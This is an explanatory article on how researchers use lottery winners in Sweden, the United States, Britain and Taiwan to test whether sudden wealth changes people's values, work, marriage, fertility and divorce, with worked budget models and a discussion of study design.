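# Lottery wins and sudden wealth as tests of whether human values stay stable

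## How a lottery win can test whether values change

A large lottery prize changes what a person can afford and, at first, almost nothing else. Because the draw is random, winners resemble people who held the same kind of ticket and lost. Researchers have used this since 1978, when the psychologist Philip Brickman and his colleagues compared the happiness of 22 winners of the Illinois State Lottery with that of 22 people from the same areas. Economists and political scientists have since followed winners in Sweden, Britain, the Netherlands, the United States and elsewhere, measuring how much they work, how they vote and how satisfied they are. They call such unexpected, unearned money a windfall.

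The same evidence bears on value stability, which is whether people's values stay the same when their circumstances change, even if much of their behavior does not. People who believe that money corrupts expect a lottery win to change the winner's values, while those who believe that money only brings out what was already there expect the values to stay the same. Both groups expect winners to behave differently after the win, so watching how winners behave does not settle the question.

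### Choices, opinions and values

A choice is what a person does, an opinion is what they think of a policy or a fact, and a value is something they want for its own sake or hold to be right. Suppose a nurse wins $300,000. If she gives up her night shifts, her choices have changed. If she turns against a tax on fortunes, one of her opinions has changed. Her values have changed only if, say, she stops caring whether her patients recover or comes to think that cheating on a tax return isn't wrong.

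Economists call the change in a person's choices that comes from having more money a wealth effect. It can occur while the person's values stay the same, and it sometimes looks like a change of character. In *Financial Windfalls, Portfolio Allocations, and Risk Preferences*, Briggs, Cesarini and colleagues found that Swedish lottery winners put a smaller share of their investments into risky assets, about 5 percentage points less for each $100,000 won. They also show that the drop is consistent with constant relative risk aversion, the textbook assumption that a person will stake the same fraction of total wealth whatever the total is, so it need not mean that winning made people more timid. For example, a worker with future wages worth $900,000 today and savings of $100,000 might want 5% of the total in shares. That is $50,000, or half her savings. If she then wins $100,000 and her attitude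 to risk stays the same, she will want $55,000 in shares, which is just over a quarter of her savings, now $200,000.

Opinions can move under fixed values too. Until the late 2000s Sweden levied a yearly tax on fortunes, at a rate of 1.5% on wealth above 1.5 million Swedish kronor (SEK). As Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues (2024) work out in *Pocketbook Politics*, the winner of a $100,000 prize would owe up to $803 a year if parliament brought that tax back. Somebody who has always judged taxes by what they cost him now has a new reason to dislike this one, and he reaches the new opinion by the old standard. (Swedish winners did turn against taxes on wealth, a result that belongs with the evidence on politics.)

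Opinions and values are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. One man may oppose an inheritance tax because his children would pay it, and another because he thinks parents have a right to pass on what they own, but both would give the same answer on a questionnaire. Comparing answers across many questions helps somewhat to distinguish the two. Winners who change their minds only about taxes they would pay themselves have probably followed their interests. A shift on matters that do not affect their finances, such as honesty or fate, would be harder to explain by self-interest.

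### A household that gives away 2%

A small budget model makes the distinction exact. A household with an income of $50,000 a year always gives 2% of its income to charity, which is $1,000 before the win. In the simplest version, the household divides its income Y between its own consumption c and its gifts g to maximize 0.98 ln c + 0.02 ln g. The two weights represent what the household cares about, and the best choice is g = 0.02Y at any income.

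The household then wins $100,000. To compare a one-off sum with yearly income, researchers convert it into an annuity, the constant yearly payment that the sum could finance over a given period. Brännlund and colleagues use 20 years and an interest rate of 2%. If payments start at once, a prize P finances a yearly payment A such that P = A(1 + 1/1.02 + 1/1.02² + … + 1/1.02¹⁹). The bracket sums to about 16.68, so A is $5,996. The household's income therefore rises to roughly $56,000. Because the weights it gives to gifts and its own consumption haven't changed, its gifts rise to about $1,120 and its own consumption rises from $49,000 to nearly $54,900.

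The answer depends on how many years the prize is spread over. Over 40 years, the same prize yields only about $3,600 a year, and gifts rise to $1,072. This is one reason researchers need to know how winners plan to use the money before they infer values from spending.

If a household's gifts fell from $1,000 to $600 after the win, that would be a clear case of changed values. The share of income it gave would have dropped from 2% to about 1.1%, and no reasonable account of fixed values predicts that people will give fewer dollars because they have more. Smaller shifts are harder to interpret. Suppose a second household sets aside $30,000 for necessities and gives 5% of the rest. It also gives $1,000 on an income of $50,000, but after the prize it gives $1,300, or 2.3% of its income. Its share has risen although its rule is the same, and an observer who assumed it gave a fixed 2% of income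 would wrongly conclude that money had made it more generous. A shift in spending shares is therefore evidence of changed values only when it is larger than extra money alone would produce, and researchers rarely know precisely how much that is.

Direct questions about right and wrong avoid the budget problem, since respondents can condemn or excuse a practice without spending money. Winners may give answers that make them look good, but losing players may do so too, so the difference between the two groups stays informative unless the win itself changes the wish to look good. In 2009 Robert Östling, an economist at the Stockholm School of Economics, proposed a model in which people who suddenly have more money buy more of what he calls immoral goods and then soften their moral view of those goods to match. Brännlund and colleagues tested this idea with a measure built from seven questions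 on whether various kinds of behaviour are morally defensible, and found no sign of the softening.

A broken promise would be the most vivid evidence that a win had changed someone's values, but it would not be conclusive. A person who vowed for years to give away half of any jackpot, then won one and kept it all, may have valued the same things throughout and misjudged what she would do with real money. To use promises as a test, a researcher would need a record of them from before the draw, but the Swedish researchers, who have the best data on winners, questioned players only afterwards.

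Labour economists who study lottery winners mostly assume that values stay stable. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, write that winnings isolate the effect of unearned income while preferences and wages stay fixed. The random draw ensures that winners had, on average, the same preferences as other players beforehand, but not that their preferences stayed the same afterwards. If a win did change what people want, a study of earnings would count that change, undetected, as part of the wealth effect. This means the evidence on choices cannot establish value stability on its own, and the few studies that ask winners questions matter more than their number suggests.

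### Why chance matters

The obvious alternative to a lottery study is to compare rich people with poor people. This can be very misleading, because the difference, called an income gradient, mixes the effect of money with everything else that distinguishes the two groups, such as schooling, parents and health. For example, wealthier people live longer, but *Wealth, Health, and Child Development* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2016) ruled out an effect of wealth on ten-year mortality among Swedish lottery players even one sixth as large as the gradient. Most of that gradient, at least in Sweden, comes from something other than money. If richer people turned out to hold different moral values, money might not be the main reason for that either.

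Comparing winners with losers is better, but people who buy more tickets are more likely to win, and they may differ from lighter players in temperament, income or age. A fair comparison therefore needs matched controls, who had the same chance of winning the same prizes as the winner but won nothing or a small prize. To find them, a researcher must know the rules of the lottery and how many tickets each person held. The Swedish data are unusual because they include this information.

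### Four Swedish samples

The Swedish data cover more than 400,000 people who won about a billion dollars in total. David Cesarini, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and several colleagues assembled the data and linked each player to government registers through the personal identification number that every resident has. The players come from four samples, and the method for making fair comparisons differs between samples.

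Two samples come from Triss, a scratch card that the state gaming company Svenska Spel sells in nearly every Swedish shop. Certain winning cards entitle the holder to draw a prize on a morning television show. In the lump-sum version, the winner picks a ticket from a stack and receives between about $7,000 and $700,000. In the monthly version, the winner draws one ticket for the size of a monthly payment, from $1,400 to $7,000, and another for its duration, from 10 to 50 years. The researchers convert the monthly payments into a present value at an interest rate of 2%. They have no list of the people whose cards won nothing, so they compare guests on the show with one another. They group guests who drew the same type of prize in the same year from the same official list of prizes. Within each group, chance determines whether someone wins, for example, $7,000 or $300,000.

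Kombi is a monthly subscription lottery with about 500,000 participants, and its profits go to the Swedish Social Democratic Party. The researchers know how many tickets each participant held and who won a million SEK (about $145,000) or more. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) uses an imaginary woman to illustrate how the researchers match winners to controls. She was born in 1957, held two tickets in March 2003 and won a million SEK. Her controls are women born in 1957 who also held two tickets that month but did not win a large prize. The researchers use up to 100 controls for each winner in studies based on registers, and they used four for the survey.

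The last sample comes from prize-linked savings accounts, which gave holders a chance to win cash prizes. Every 100 SEK in an account counted as one ticket. Some prizes were fixed sums, from 1,000 to 2 million SEK, and others paid 1, 10 or 100 times the balance, up to a ceiling. Among people who won the same number of fixed prizes in the same draw, the prize amount does not depend on the balance, so the researchers compare them as a group. Prizes that multiply the balance are larger for people with larger balances, so the researchers match each winner of these prizes with other winners in the same draw whose balances were nearly identical. They recovered the balances by digitising almost 200 million rows of old microfiche.

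If the grouping works, players' characteristics from before the draw should not predict prize size within a group. Cesarini and colleagues checked this with characteristics including age, sex, education, income and spells in hospital. When they ignored the groups, these characteristics predicted prize size more than chance would explain (p < 0.001), but when they compared players only within groups, the relationship was no longer significant (p = 0.495). A similar check by Brännlund and colleagues on the children of winners failed at first because family size was related to the amount won, for reasons they could not discover. The sample passed after they dropped families with four or more children.

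### The survey of 2016

Registers record incomes, marriages and deaths but not values, so the researchers needed a questionnaire. In the autumn of 2016, Statistics Sweden, the national statistics agency, mailed one on their behalf to 4,820 people aged 75 or younger from the Triss and Kombi samples. The researchers left out the savings accounts because nearly all the large prizes there dated from the 1980s and 1990s, and many of the holders had died. Each envelope contained a gift certificate for 100 SEK. People who did not reply got up to three reminders, and the agency telephoned a random 501 of those who still had not replied, of whom 111 agreed to a shorter interview. In the end, 3,362 people (69%) responded.

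The researchers left lotteries out of the invitation because people who have just thought about their jackpot may answer questions on luck, happiness or taxes differently. Swedish rules required them to explain somewhere how they had chosen the recipients, so the letter gave the address of a website with the details, and only six people visited it.

Missing answers could still bias the comparison, for instance if winners who had become selfish threw the survey away. Lindqvist and colleagues checked for this and found that prize size did not affect the chance of replying, that respondents were as well balanced within their groups as everyone invited, and that the effect of a prize on wealth, debt and income was much the same with and without the people who never replied. None of these tests can exclude a change that kept some winners from answering and made others more willing, and Brännlund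 and colleagues acknowledge this.

The wins had happened 5 to 22 years earlier, and much of the money was gone by then. Brännlund and colleagues estimate that about 20% of a lump-sum prize was still visible in the Swedish wealth register ten years after the win, not counting cars, paintings and most home improvements. This timing suits a search for lasting changes, but a moral lapse that ended two years after the win would not show up.

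Most of the respondents had won modest sums or nothing:

| Prize after tax (2011 dollars) | Respondents |
|---|---|
| None (Kombi controls) | 747 |
| $5,000 to $10,000 | 554 |
| $10,000 to $50,000 | 1,261 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 138 |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 247 |
| $200,000 to $400,000 | 216 |
| $400,000 to $600,000 | 104 |
| $600,000 to $1 million | 87 |
| More than $1 million | 8 |

### From answers to an estimate

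The researchers turn the answers into a single number with a regression, a method of fitting the line that best relates one quantity to others. Their equation is

y = αL + Xβ + Zγ + ε.

Here y is a person's answer, L is the prize in units of $100,000, and X is a set of indicators for the person's group of comparable players. Z contains characteristics from the year before the draw, such as age and income, which are included only to make the estimate more precise. ε is the part of the answer that the other terms don't explain. The aim is to estimate α, the average effect on the answer of each $100,000 won.

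The group indicators X are essential because they make the regression compare each player only with other members of the same group. Suppose a Kombi winner with a prize of $145,000 answers 7 on some scale, and her four controls average 6. The estimated effect from her group is one point per $145,000, or 0.69 points per $100,000. The regression combines the estimates from all groups and gives more weight to groups whose prizes differ more.

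That weighting explains why the variation in prizes within groups falls by 99% when Brännlund and colleagues remove the 662 respondents, a fifth of the total, who won more than $100,000. The weight of each pair of respondents depends on the square of the difference between their prizes. Two Triss winners with $7,000 and $9,000 hardly differ in wealth, so comparing their answers reveals almost nothing about the effect of money. A pair with $7,000 and $307,000 are 150 times as far apart, and so count 22,500 times as much. The result therefore depends mostly on how the answers of the 662 large winners compare with those of the 2,700 people with small prizes or none.

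The questions use different answer scales, so the researchers express effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much people's answers to the same question vary. On a life satisfaction question scored from 0 to 10, one SD among these respondents was 1.93 points, so an effect of 0.05 SD would be about a tenth of a point.

For most outcomes in the survey, the standard error, which measures the margin of chance around an estimate, was about 0.015 SD per $100,000. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects the data do not rule out, therefore extends about 0.03 SD to either side of the estimate. This is narrow by the standards of the field, but a null result rules out only effects outside its interval, and Brännlund and colleagues note that they could not detect an effect of 0.01 SD per $100,000. Small effects could also add up over larger wins. If the effect grows linearly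 with the prize, an interval of 0.03 SD per $100,000 leaves room for an effect of 0.3 SD at $1 million, and only eight respondents won more than $1 million.

Fitting a straight line assumes that every extra dollar has the same effect, though the first probably matters more than the last. Lindqvist and colleagues argue that the error is tolerable for prizes of this size. The median player in their sample could expect about $1.37 million of household income over the rest of their life. If satisfaction follows the logarithm of lifetime income, as much research indicates, the last dollar of a $400,000 prize adds about three quarters as much as the first. The researchers also repeated the analysis without prizes above 4 million SEK (about $580,000) and got similar results with larger margins of error.

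A straight-line fit cannot show opposite changes that cancel out. If a win made half of the winners kinder and the other half harsher, α could be zero even though nearly everybody's values had changed. The researchers split the respondents by sex, age, earlier income, years since the win and type of prize, which would reveal such a pattern only if the direction of change differed between those groups.

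### Plans filed in advance

When a survey has dozens of questions, a researcher who tries several versions of each measure, drops some inconvenient respondents and reports whatever looks striking can produce a "finding" from noise without intending to deceive. To prevent this, the Swedish team published an analysis plan before Statistics Sweden released any answers to them. The plan specified who would be in the sample, the main outcomes, the equation, how they would treat missing values and outliers, and which further checks they would run. Lindqvist and colleagues write that they wanted to eliminate their own freedom of decision altogether. Their papers label any analysis they thought of later "post hoc", and those results deserve less trust.

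Even with a plan, testing many outcomes makes a false positive more likely. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Brännlund and colleagues had seven main outcomes. If there were no true effects, seven independent tests would have about a 30% chance (1 − 0.95⁷) of producing at least one significant result.

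To correct for running seven tests at once, the researchers keep the real answers and shuffle the prizes at random among the members of each group, which breaks any link between money and answers. They repeat the shuffle and the whole analysis 10,000 times and count how often at least one of the seven tests gives a result as extreme as the real one. The clearest political finding, a turn against taxes on wealth and property, had a p-value of 0.005 on its own and 0.023 after the correction, so it remained statistically significant.

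This correction protects against false discoveries, but it also makes real effects less likely to count as significant. Somebody who hopes to show that values do not change could therefore misuse it. Reading the uncorrected estimate and its confidence interval alongside the corrected result helps guard against this. *Pocketbook Politics* is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, although Lindqvist and colleagues published their study of the same survey in a peer-reviewed journal.

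### American tax records and British panels

Researchers in the United States have no list of losing players, but they can identify winners from tax forms. State lotteries report a winner to the tax authorities when the prize is at least $600 and at least 300 times the ticket price. Golosov and colleagues collected these reports for 1999 to 2016 and linked them to the winners' other tax records.

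Golosov and colleagues then followed people's earnings from before the win to after it. This removes the effect of anything constant about a person, but earnings also change with age and the economy, so they added a comparison group of people who won later. For example, they could use the earnings of someone who won in 2012 to estimate how a 2008 winner's earnings would have changed between 2008 and 2011 without the money. The comparison assumes that people who win at some point have similar gambling habits and that the year they win is luck. Adding this group barely changed the estimates, which suggests that ordinary economic trends were not distorting them.

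The design works less well over long periods. To measure an effect ten years after a win, a researcher needs people who will win more than ten years later, and an 18-year window contains few of them. The Swedish controls don't have this problem. A more basic limitation for studying values is that tax returns record earnings, marriages and addresses, but not what taxpayers believe is right.

The American team also convert prizes into yearly income differently. One of their methods spreads the winnings over the rest of the winner's expected life instead of a fixed 20 years. Another makes no assumption about what winners do and calculates the yearly amount from the investment income they report. The two methods gave very similar answers, which Golosov and colleagues take as a sign that American winners save most of the money for later. Their estimates of how much winners cut back on work are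 larger than those from Sweden and the Netherlands. They warn against applying one country's figure to another, and the same caution applies to a study of values in Sweden.

British researchers have had the opposite problem, with detailed survey questions but poor information about the lottery. The British Household Panel Survey followed more than 10,000 people from 1991, and from 1997 its interviewers asked about windfalls in the previous year. Powdthavee, Boyce and Wood (2011), in *Can Money Change Who We Are?*, used it to study personality, which the interviewers measured with 15 statements such as "I see myself as someone who worries a lot". They acknowledge that the survey identifies winners but not people who played and lost, and that it does not record how much anyone spent on tickets.

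The lack of data on how many tickets people bought is the more serious gap. People who play every week will, on average, win more over a year than people who play only at Christmas. If weekly players are also more sociable, larger winnings will be correlated with sociability even if the money had no effect on it. Powdthavee and colleagues try to correct for this with an instrument, a third variable that is related to winnings but has no separate link to personality. This method depends on an assumption that nobody can fully check, whereas the Swedish groups are based on a lottery's printed rules.

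Of the 1,053 winners whom Powdthavee and colleagues studied, 822 (78%) won less than £100, and the largest prize was £185,000. A £40 win is very unlikely to change anyone's character, so the result must rest on a small number of larger wins.

Small prizes also make estimates unreliable. The British economists Jonathan Gardner and Andrew Oswald studied 137 winners from the same panel, whose prizes averaged about $8,800, and found a statistically significant improvement in mental health. When Lindqvist and colleagues converted earlier lottery studies of wellbeing to their own scale, this estimate came to nearly 3 SD per $100,000, enough to move a person from the bottom of the population to near the top. The Swedish estimate for the same outcome is 0.013 SD. Even if the true short-run effect were 0.31 SD, a generous assumption, Lindqvist and colleagues calculated that a study with Gardner and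 Oswald's sample would have only a 6% chance of detecting it. When a study that weak does find a significant effect, the estimate is bound to be greatly exaggerated, because a smaller one would not have been significant. Evidence of personality change from the same panel calls for the same caution.

### Who plays

Lottery players are not a random sample of any country's population. Powdthavee and colleagues note that about half of people in Britain play the national lottery. In Sweden, researchers could check their players against registers. Across the whole data set, players were about ten years older than the average adult in the year of the win. After adjusting for age and sex, Lindqvist and colleagues found that survey respondents were somewhat less likely than other Swedes to have gone to college (25.8% against 30.1%) and earned slightly more ($35,000 a year against $32,000). More of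 them were born in Sweden (92.4% against 83.8%), partly because the comparison sample dates from 2010, after years of immigration. They were about as likely as other Swedes to be married.

Brännlund and colleagues report that 48.4% of the lottery players supported left-wing parties, against 42.3% in a comparable sample of the population, as one would expect when one of the lotteries raises money for the Social Democrats. This affects whom the result describes, but it does not bias the comparison between winners and controls, since both groups lean the same way.

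Differences that no register records are more worrying. People who buy lottery tickets may care more about money than people who don't, or dream more about what they would do with it, and someone who has imagined winning for twenty years may be less shaken by a win than someone who never thought about it. Asking the moral questions of people with prize-linked savings accounts would have helped, because about half of Swedes had one in the 1980s and opening a bank account doesn't require a taste for gambling. Those savers are in the registers, but only people who had chosen to buy a ticket were asked the questions.

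## Work, marriage and children after a win

The studies of work and family include the Swedes with prize-linked savings accounts, who were not asked about their moral views, because the registers of earnings, marriages and births cover everyone. These studies show what people do when money suddenly frees them to work less, marry, have a child or leave a marriage. If winners' values stay the same, they should use that freedom in ways that fit what they already wanted.

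### How much less winners work

Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, examined 247,425 wins by Swedes aged 21 to 64. Winners' yearly earnings before tax fell by about $1,070 for every $100,000 won. The fall came almost at once and lasted at least ten years, shrinking only as older winners reached the age when they would have retired anyway. After a prize of a million SEK (about $140,000), the average winner earned 5.5% less than normal.

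Few winners gave up work. For each million SEK won, the share of people earning more than 25,000 SEK (about $3,500) a year dropped by 2 percentage points. Most of the fall in earnings came from shorter hours, about 1.3 fewer a week for each million SEK, or 4% of an ordinary working week. There was no clear sign that winners moved to another employer, occupation or industry, or that those over 50 retired early. Winners' income from self-employment fell by a larger percentage than their wages did, although several earlier studies had found that windfalls turn employees into entrepreneurs.

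Winners who received a lump sum cut back on work about as much as those who received monthly payments. If sudden wealth led winners to make decisions they later regretted, we would expect the lump-sum winners to have cut back more at first.

After tax the loss is smaller, about $576 a year for each $100,000, because the state collects less tax from winners and pays them slightly more in pensions and unemployment benefits. The average winner was 48.6 years old, and over the 16.4 years left until 65 this adds up to about $9,400, or 9 cents for every dollar won. Cesarini and colleagues also made a fuller calculation that allows for the winner's age. It gives an average of about 8 cents, from 17 cents for a winner aged 20 to 4 cents for one aged 60. (The team's 2015 working paper had put the average at 11 cents.)

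### The same wishes with a larger budget

A standard economic model predicts a response of this kind from people whose tastes never change. In the version that Cesarini and colleagues use, a person chooses each year how much to spend, C, and how many hours to work, h. The satisfaction from a year is

β ln(C − 20,000) + (1 − β) ln(1,880 − h).

Here 20,000 SEK is the least a person can live on, and 1,880 hours is a full-time Swedish working year after holidays. β is the weight a person puts on spending, and 1 − β is the weight they put on free time. People in the model save and borrow freely, retire at 65 and die at 80. The researchers set β to 0.866, the value that best reproduced the fall in winners' earnings over ten years.

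With these weights, people give up 13.4% of their spare resources for time off. A worker who earns 90 SEK an hour after tax, roughly the sample average, could earn 169,200 SEK a year by working every available hour, which is 149,200 more than she needs to live on. She gives up 13.4% of that surplus, or about 20,000 SEK in wages, to take 222 hours off, and works the remaining 1,658.

She then wins a million SEK at about age 49. At an interest rate of 2%, the prize gives her about 42,700 SEK a year over the 31 years she has left in the model. She again spends 13.4% of this on free time, or 5,700 SEK, which buys 64 more hours off. The actual fall in after-tax earnings was 5,760 SEK.

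The researchers picked β to fit the fall in earnings, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The same β also explains how much people normally worked, which is a better test. The model implies an average of 1,654 hours a year, and the sample average was 1,633. However, this match depends on the assumption that nobody can work more than 1,880 hours. If the ceiling were 3,000 hours, a person working 1,633 would already be giving up nearly half of her spare resources for free time, and the model would predict a far larger fall in earnings after a win than the one that occurred.

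If winning also made the worker care more about free time, raising its weight from 13.4% to 20%, she would take 426 hours off instead of 286. Her earnings would fall by about 18,400 SEK a year, more than three times the actual fall. A change that large in the typical winner would be hard to miss, but a smaller one could go unnoticed because the estimate of β has a standard error of 0.048, so the weight on free time could be between about 4% and 23%.

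The model also makes predictions about patterns the researchers did not use to choose β. It correctly predicts that the response per krona differs little between large and small prizes and between high and low earners. It does worse on age, predicting that older winners cut back more each year because they have fewer years in which to spend the money. In the data, they cut back slightly less, though the difference between age groups was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that something outside the model, such as the skills people build up at work, may explain the mismatch.

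### American and British winners

The best-known earlier estimate comes from Massachusetts, where Guido Imbens, Donald Rubin and Bruce Sacerdote (2001) surveyed lottery players and, with their consent, obtained their earnings from tax records. They concluded that people reduce their earnings by about 11% of any unearned income they receive. Cesarini and colleagues caution that this result was sensitive to a small number of people who won more than $2 million, and to corrections for players who did not answer the survey. Using the same model and a 2% interest rate for both places, they got 14% for Massachusetts and 13% for Sweden.

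Golosov and colleagues found a much larger response in the United States than the European studies did. For each $100 of extra wealth, households earned about $2.30 less a year, with a fall of $1.30 in the poorest quarter of households and $3.10 in the richest. For each extra dollar of yearly income from a prize, households earned about 50 cents less from work, spent 60 cents more on consumption and paid 10 cents less in tax on their earnings. Golosov and colleagues argue that earlier American estimates were too low because those studies understated the fall in earnings and overstated how much richer a prize made the winner. Their own estimates remain larger than the European ones when they use comparable measures.

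The difference between rich and poor American households does not fit the formula above, in which everybody gives up the same share of extra income for free time, but it can still fit unchanged tastes. A household that has been putting off dental work and car repairs has good reason to spend a prize on those first, and a well-paid worker loses more earnings than a cashier by taking an hour off. But because people's fixed tastes could take so many forms, a response of 50 cents is no better evidence for or against changed values than one of 13 cents.

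*Effects of Lottery Wins on Household Labor Supply* (Belloc, Molina and Velilla, 2025) uses British Household Panel Survey data on 1,069 couples from 1997 to 2008. Husbands' working hours did not change when either spouse won. Wives who won more than £1,000 worked about 120 fewer hours a year, both one and two years later. Wives also worked about 31 fewer hours in a year when their husbands won £500 or less.

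It is hard to believe that money caused that last result. At the Swedish rate, a £500 prize would lower the winner's own earnings by about £5 a year, roughly an hour's pay. Belloc and colleagues compared each couple with itself in other years, and couples may gamble more in years when the wife is working less. They also included only couples who stayed together and in which both partners kept working, so anyone who quit or divorced after a win is missing. In the larger Swedish sample, the estimated response was slightly smaller for women than for men, and the researchers could rule out a response among women more than 9% greater than men's.

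None of this measures how much work means to winners. Sociologists have asked winners directly, including H. Roy Kaplan in the United States in the 1980s and Bengt Furåker and Anna Hedenus in Sweden in 2009. But a survey can reach winners only after they have won, so someone who calls work the center of her life may always have felt that way. To detect a change, researchers would have to ask matched controls the same question. The 2016 Swedish survey comes closest, with a question about a six-hour working day. Winners liked the idea, but that is an opinion about policy and belongs with the evidence on politics.

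### Whose wishes the money serves

Cesarini and colleagues found that it matters which spouse wins the lottery. For each $100,000 won, married winners cut their own yearly earnings by about $980, while their spouses cut theirs by $520. Economists often treat a couple as a single decision-maker with one set of wishes, which implies that it should make no difference who held the ticket.

Couples often buy scratch cards together, so the person who appears on television may not be the sole owner. When the researchers dropped the scratch-card lottery and kept only the savings accounts and subscriptions, which belong to a named person, the gap between winners and their spouses widened (p = 0.015). The gap also remained among couples in which both spouses had taken part in the winning draw, so it is unlikely to arise simply because winners were keener gamblers. In these comparisons the winner accounted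 for 79% to 89% of the couple's total reduction in work, close to the share of the visible winnings that winners in the same lotteries kept in their own names.

A household can start to behave differently after a win even if neither spouse wants anything new. If a husband has always wanted to fish on Fridays and his wife has always wanted him at work, he may get his way after winning a prize in his own name. A neighbor who saw him stop working Fridays might mistakenly think the money had made him lazy.

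### Weddings

Winning money makes single people more likely to marry. Bulman, Goodman and Isen (2025), in *The Effect of Financial Resources on Marriage and Fertility*, followed more than 888,000 Americans who won at least $1,000 between the ages of 25 and 44. Like Golosov and colleagues, they compared winners with people who won later, and they also compared winners of larger and smaller prizes. Each $100,000 won made single winners 2.7 percentage points more likely to be married a year later. Prizes above $250,000 raised the likelihood by 8.8 points, much less than in proportion to their size. Men and women responded about equally.

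Only about half of the American effect remained after five years. Bulman and colleagues attribute this to a mix of marriages that would never have happened without the money, marriages that would have happened later anyway, and new marriages that soon ended.

Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Fortunate Families?*, studied about 88,000 wins by Swedes aged 18 to 44. A prize of a million SEK raised an unmarried winner's chance of marrying by 2.3 percentage points within two years, 3.3 points within five and 2.5 points within ten. The relative increase shrank from 25% at two years to 9% at ten because more of the other players had also married by then. The effect came mainly from men, whose chance of marrying within five years rose by 4.7 points, or 30%. The estimates for women were positive but too small to distinguish from zero. The difference between men and women was not statistically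 significant, so it may be due to chance.

In Taiwan the effect also appeared only among men. Tsai, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Financial Resources on Fertility*, tracked 406,922 winners aged 20 to 44 and found that NT$5 million (about $165,000) raised marriage rates by 3.8 percentage points. Taiwanese shops print lottery numbers on their receipts, so people enter one of the country's lotteries just by shopping, and the winners closely resemble the general population in age, income and wealth. The results are therefore less likely to apply only to people who like to gamble.

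To compare the three countries, Cesarini and colleagues converted the estimates to the effect of $100,000 after tax, measured five years after the win. They used 2022 versions of the American and Taiwanese studies. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Country | Single winners who are married (percentage points) | Extra children per 100 winners |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.18 (0.51) | 0.07 (0.47) |
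| Sweden | 2.40 (0.85) | 2.11 (0.90) |
| Taiwan | 1.00 (0.38) | 1.36 (0.40) |
| Combined, weighted by precision | 1.22 (0.29) | 0.95 (0.29) |

The increase in marriage after a win may reflect the wishes of possible partners as much as those of the winner. In Sweden the increase was largest among men with below-average incomes, and Bulman and colleagues found some evidence that American winners married people with above-average wages. A man who has wanted to marry for years may become more attractive to partners once he has money.

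Cesarini and colleagues point out that their data cannot separate two explanations for this. If partners look for basic financial security, making everyone richer would lead to more weddings. If they compare suitors with one another, it would change little, because the ranking would stay the same.

### Births

Findings on children vary more between countries. In the United States, winners were slightly more likely than others to have a child in the year after the win, but five years on they had no more children in total than others. Bulman and colleagues can rule out an increase of more than one child per 100 winners for each $100,000 won. The early births were mostly to people without children, and most coincided with a new marriage. These new parents were also much less likely than other new parents to work or study in the following years, which suggests that the money let them stay at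 home with a baby sooner than they could otherwise have afforded to.

Taiwanese winners had 6 more children per 100 people within six years for each NT$5 million won, an increase of roughly 20%. At the exchange rate, that is about 3.6 per $100,000, well above the figure in the table, which comes from the older version of the study. Again the effect came mainly from people having their first child. Tsai and colleagues estimate that about 29% of the extra births came from the increase in marriage. Winners who were already parents were more likely to buy homes in neighborhoods that send many students to leading universities, and to send their children abroad to study.

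In Sweden, winning a million SEK led to about 3 more children per 100 winners within ten years. Men had 5.6 more per 100, a 14% increase, while the estimates for women were smaller and not statistically significant. Cesarini and colleagues attribute 20% to 40% of the men's extra children to the additional time they spent married. The difference between men and women was greatest among winners over 35, which the researchers explain by the earlier decline in women's fertility.

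In 1832 Georgia distributed land by lottery, and the winners received plots worth about five years of an unskilled laborer's pay. According to Cesarini and colleagues, Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie (2016) found that winners had 0.18 more children than losers on average, and that the difference lasted for the 18 years covered by the study. But children also worked on Georgia farms in the 1830s, so families with more land had another reason to want them.

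### Divorces

Winning does not generally protect an existing marriage. In the United States, each $100,000 won lowered a married winner's chance of still being married five years later by about one percentage point. The comparable estimate for Sweden is an increase of half a point, but its margin of error includes the American result. The Swedish effect also differs between husbands and wives.

Winning a million SEK raised a married woman's chance of divorcing within two years by 3.7 percentage points in Sweden, nearly doubling the usual 4% risk. By ten years the difference had almost vanished, and Cesarini and colleagues found that the short-run and long-run effects differed significantly (p = 0.005). Only women with below-median incomes became more likely to divorce. The effect was larger when the researchers left out the largest prizes, which suggests that a woman needs enough money to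 live on her own and that more matters little.

When a husband won, the likelihood of divorce over ten years appeared to fall by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers give this result little weight. The drop shrank to 0.8 points when they included players up to the age of 64, and to 2.2 when they excluded the largest prizes. It was also no longer statistically significant in a more reliable test that reshuffles the prizes at random.

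Cesarini and colleagues offer an explanation for why wives' wins should lead to divorce when husbands' wins do not. They describe a couple who stay together as long as each is better off married than single. If the wife does most of the housework and has little time to enjoy extra money while married, a prize would improve single life for her more than married life. A husband who does less at home may get more from the money if he stays married. In this account, neither spouse's tastes change, and the prize only changes how married life compares with single life.

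The explanation works only if the winner keeps more than half of the money after a divorce. Swedish law divides a couple's property equally unless they have agreed otherwise, so in 2017 the team doubted that the threat of divorce could explain how winning couples behaved. They have since examined what couples actually own before and after separating. In roughly 30% of married couples with children, one spouse held at least 80% of the household's wealth before the separation, and the imbalance continued after it.

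A similar comparison is possible between American states, because in some of them property acquired during marriage belongs equally to both spouses, while in others a judge has more discretion over how to divide it. Bulman and colleagues found that the increase in divorce came from the states with more discretion, where a winner may keep more of the prize.

### Does money only speed up existing plans?

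Many of these results would make sense if money simply let people do sooner what they already wanted to do. In that case, winners should move ahead of comparable players for a few years, and the others should then catch up. American births follow this pattern closely, as do some American weddings. The shrinking relative effect on marriage in Sweden also fits, although the researchers could not rule out a constant effect over time.

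People held back by a lack of money should also respond most to a win, and this is roughly what happened. Marriage rose most among American winners who were young or had no savings, and among Swedish men with low incomes. In Taiwan, winners who had been less wealthy before the win accounted for more of the extra children. The Swedish comparisons between income groups are only suggestive, because the researchers split their sample many ways and some of the groups were small.

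Other results suggest that winning does more than change the timing of people's choices. Swedish men who won still had more children than other men ten years later, and the Georgia winners still had more after 18 years. The other Swedish men may yet catch up, since men can still father children after those ten years, but so far the winners appear to have had additional children rather than the same number sooner. The evidence from work is stronger, because winners took somewhat more free time every year for at least a decade instead of just retiring a few years early.

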